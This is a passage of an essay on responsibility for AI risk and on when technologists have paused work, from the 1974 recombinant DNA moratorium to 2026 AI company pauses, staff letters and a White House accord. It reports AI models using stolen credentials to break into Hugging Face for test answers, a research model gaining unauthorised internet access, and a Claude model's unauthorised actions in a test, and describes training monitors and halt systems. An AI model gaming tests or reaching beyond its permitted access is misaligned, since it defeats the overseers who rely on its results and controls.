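
He also rejects "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. If it excuses the first person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an action as a cause if, with no substitute available, the harm would not have happened without it. We can use this rule to assign responsibility afterwards, but it doesn't settle whether George should take the job, so a person could accept it and still agree with Glover about how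 to choose.

Blame is harder to assign when thousands of people contribute. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, and AI development is a clear example. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how one group may define the problem that a model should solve, while others train it, evaluate it and monitor it after release. A salesman interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody fully accountable for the whole. When asked who should make difficult trade-offs, the study's participants consistently named other people and institutions.

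More precise questions make the problem smaller. Thompson notes that it may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions while drilling the well. With AI, an investigator could ask who approved a release despite an unexplained test result. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) write that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that a group can do harm for which none of its members is responsible. Elsewhere they distinguish that situation from one where several people are each responsible for a different feature of the outcome. The second description seems to fit most AI companies better.

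Some critics fear that explaining people's conduct by the institutions they work in excuses the individuals. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, found this fault in the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming anyone, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. He argues that this also weakened its proposals, because reformers can't redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and what else they could have done. An account of AI development that blamed everything on "the race" would have the same weakness, and would give everyone in the race an excuse to continue.

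Diane Vaughan argued about NASA that blaming individuals leaves the same pressures in place for their successors. Thompson accepts much of this. He writes that even after investigators have blamed everyone who made a mistake, the harm usually exceeds the sum of their faults. He proposes making particular people responsible for the structure itself. They would watch for dangerous incentives and gaps in oversight, have the power to change them or recommend changes, and take the blame if they ignored a known defect. They would need both independence and detailed knowledge of the organisation, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people they are supposed to check.

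Responsibility for AI need not fall on companies alone. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned primary responsibility for most risks both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Similarly, aircraft manufacturers and regulators both have to prevent crashes. A government's failure to regulate does not excuse a developer, just as a lax inspector does not excuse a manufacturer that sells a faulty aircraft. Within a company, the people who set deadlines and decide which models to train bear more responsibility than a new engineer because they have more ways to change what happens.

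## When have technologists slowed down or stopped?

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, including some they had planned themselves. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied, which shows that scientists can resist ambition and competition.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

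Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to put foreign genes into bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon do similar work. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee published its letter in *Science* in July 1974. Cohen and Boyer both signed it, although few people had more to gain from using the method.

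The committee asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The rest of molecular biology could continue. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next.

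That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to end the moratorium and match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the NIH turned the agreement into guidelines for the scientists it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

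The moratorium held partly because it lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the field. Few laboratories had the skills to break it, and their scientists mostly knew one another. Anyone who broke it would have had to publish the result to get credit, which would have revealed the breach. Since everybody had stopped, nobody lost a race for priority by waiting. Hardly any money was at stake, because Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company to use the method, until 1976.

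The scientists were also protecting themselves. At Asilomar, lawyers warned them that people who caught an infection from a laboratory could sue, and participants recalled that the warning had made the mood more serious. Some of the scientists feared that if they could not agree on rules themselves, politicians would impose much stricter ones.

Critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mainly with laboratory safety, which scientists could claim as their own subject. People who cleaned the laboratories or lived nearby had no vote, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

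In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The scientists' fear that outsiders would shut down their work was exaggerated, at least in Cambridge.

### Technologies that people left alone

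One famous case could be a fluke, so some researchers have looked for others. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several, including human cloning, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators kept the vaccine out of human trials for decades. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including weapons that governments considered and then gave up.

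Lists of technologies that were slowed or stopped can make restraint look more common than it is. They may include projects that few people were tempted to continue. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961, mainly because it was impractical and missiles could do the job. Other technologies return later, as recombinant DNA research did within a year, or continue in secret. A list from 1980 would have included biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was still making.

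The lists can also miss cases, because someone who thinks of a dangerous invention and tells nobody leaves no record. No one knows how many tempting technologies there have been in total, so a list of fifty abandoned ones is not enough to tell whether people usually hold back or hardly ever do. In many of the cases, regulators or voters stopped the work while the builders wanted to go on. Restraint can also lead to deaths, as the strep A vaccine shows.

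The collections show that people don't always build whatever is possible and profitable, but they are of little help in estimating how likely AI builders are to stop.

### Thirteen signatures, and some resignations

The first well-known collective safety protest at frontier AI companies was about the freedom to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter claiming a "right to warn" the public. Six withheld their names, The Hill reported. The group argued that while governments did not hold the companies to account, employees were among the few people who could, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking to anyone except the companies.

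Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also asked the companies to drop any agreement that banned criticism over risk, set up an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and tolerate open criticism, but they did not ask anyone to build more slowly.

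People who resigned from AI companies in 2026 gave different reasons. Jon Benton left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon followed on 9 September, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He left the industry altogether, NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports. David Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of fixing problems after release, while Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch left Google DeepMind over its military work.

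None of them ended a project by leaving, but unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, they could explain themselves in public. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* credits Coxon's resignation with helping to bring fears about AI into the mainstream. Three days later, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The resignation may have affected his timing, but Anthropic had promised at the start of the month to say more within weeks about slowing down, so he would probably have published something anyway.

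### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day. These included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight. But each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow ...", and the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools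 to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The staff had asked for a way to slow AI development and left open when anyone should use it, but some journalists took this for a demand to slow down at once. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Information Age wrote that they had "begged" it to. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described the request correctly on the day it was made. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

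The modest request drew support from people who disagreed about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith also signed, as did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned.

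OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic had already proposed in June that companies find a coordinated way to pause, when OpenAI was arguing for a different approach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta declined to comment to CNN, although its chief scientist had signed the statement.

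Many staff risked little by signing because their employers approved. About a quarter of them still signed anonymously, compared with nearly half of the thirteen in 2024. Thezvi also passes on a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. People who did not sign may have agreed, or may not have heard about it yet.

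The claim about competition is also convenient because it explains, without blaming anyone, why people keep building. But the signatories also asked for a way for a government to slow every company at once, which would remove the excuse that stopping alone is pointless. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement created "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Each signatory now knew that more than a thousand others had the same worry, while the weapons designers at Livermore had never learned that their colleagues shared theirs.

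The chief executives went further in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked outside computer systems. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to learn how to control the models. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

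They did not all mean the same thing. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could keep racing to develop AI in private.

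The government they had asked for help did not want a slowdown. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese state media were also dismissive. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was more receptive to the reasoning behind Anthropic's June proposal, but noted that a useful pause would need laboratories in both countries. Later in September, the two governments at least agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

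### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work unilaterally. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, where two OpenAI models had used stolen credentials to look for the answers to a security test they were taking. The second came after the company found early evidence in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

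OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers tried smaller ones, checked the safeguards and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. Other work could restart only after OpenAI had isolated it better from the internet and from other systems.

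OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If an alarm goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which does not always reflect their goals accurately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

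The second pause came a month later, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. By the time it restarted, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet, and a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

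OpenAI had to stop again, which suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, but also that the first pause was more than a gesture, since the company was willing to repeat it. Still, OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Sanders, it had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place. Outsiders had little means of judging whether the safeguards were strong enough for a two-week pause and a partial restart to keep that promise.

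Anthropic is another example of how little outsiders can see. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a result of the July statement. The incidents are a simpler explanation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whose nonprofit helped organise the statement, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

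### Who had to agree, and who paid

Stopping was easiest where few people had to agree and the stop was short.

| | Who had to agree | Could outsiders check? | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Partly, since scientists would want to publish their results | The scientists, who lost some months of work |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | One company | Hardly, beyond what OpenAI disclosed | OpenAI, its staff and its investors |
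| A slowdown of all frontier AI | Several rival companies, and probably the United States and China | Not yet | The companies and their investors, and people who would have benefited from AI sooner |

Each extra participant makes an agreement more fragile. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, two companies have an 81 per cent chance of both keeping it, but six have only a 53 per cent chance of all keeping it. One cheat would have mattered less in 1974, because a laboratory that secretly carried on would only have published a paper a few months before its rivals. A company that secretly automated AI research might gain a lead that the others could never close.

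Google could withdraw from Project Maven without any other company's consent, and another contractor took over the work. OpenAI's pauses did not have this problem because they were too short for a rival to benefit much. The year or two that Amodei had in mind is 26 to 52 times as long as OpenAI's two weeks, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a slowdown on that scale.

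They do show that companies will accept some expense and delay. OpenAI said its new security had caused a great deal of both, and it put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). A company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers also has ordinary commercial reasons to fix the problem. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the industry could measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and by how long it has gone without a crash. Airlines compete hard, but passengers and regulators have made crashes very bad for business.

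### Protecting people who speak out

Employees uncover wrongdoing more often when the law rewards them for it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees brought 41 per cent of the cases to light, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

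Unlike fraud, many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. Laws that protect only people who report crimes would not help an engineer who thinks a lawful training run is reckless, so the thirteen also wanted promises from the companies. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, but it is too new to have much of a record.

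Employees also can't report what they don't know. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. No whistleblower at OpenAI could have raised the alarm sooner, because nobody there had noticed it.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it does to others. Nuclear power is good evidence that companies respond to it. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could have ruined them, and they went ahead after Congress capped their liability in 1957. Liability can therefore fail as a restraint when a government wants the technology badly enough to remove the threat.

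Liability also works poorly for the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for disasters that people survive. Liability is better suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim is known and the company can afford to pay for the loss.

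### Letting assessors inside

Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do for their supervisors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine models during training. Nobody outside could confirm the pauses, and this arrangement would address that weakness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

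The early evidence is encouraging but mixed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report, which suggests that METR doesn't just repeat what the company wants to hear. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

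Another limit is that overseers may find problems without getting them fixed, as has happened in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open warnings about it. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. METR has less power than a bank supervisor, since it can publish its findings but cannot order a company to stop.

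### Agreements between rivals

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models during training, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems the team and the auditor find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

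If the companies keep these promises, they will find it harder to overlook a warning sign the way NASA did. But each company chooses its own auditor, and they have no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so the companies still have the same reason to hurry. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause shows that voluntary commitments may not hold, because the company rewrote it when rivals seemed likely to go ahead.

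Musk has suggested that competitors examine one another's models before release. They would have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they might also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn a good deal about a rival's product.

A pact to develop AI more slowly also faces a legal difficulty, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Unlike the biologists who stopped together in 1974, AI companies may need permission from an administration that has told them not to slow down.
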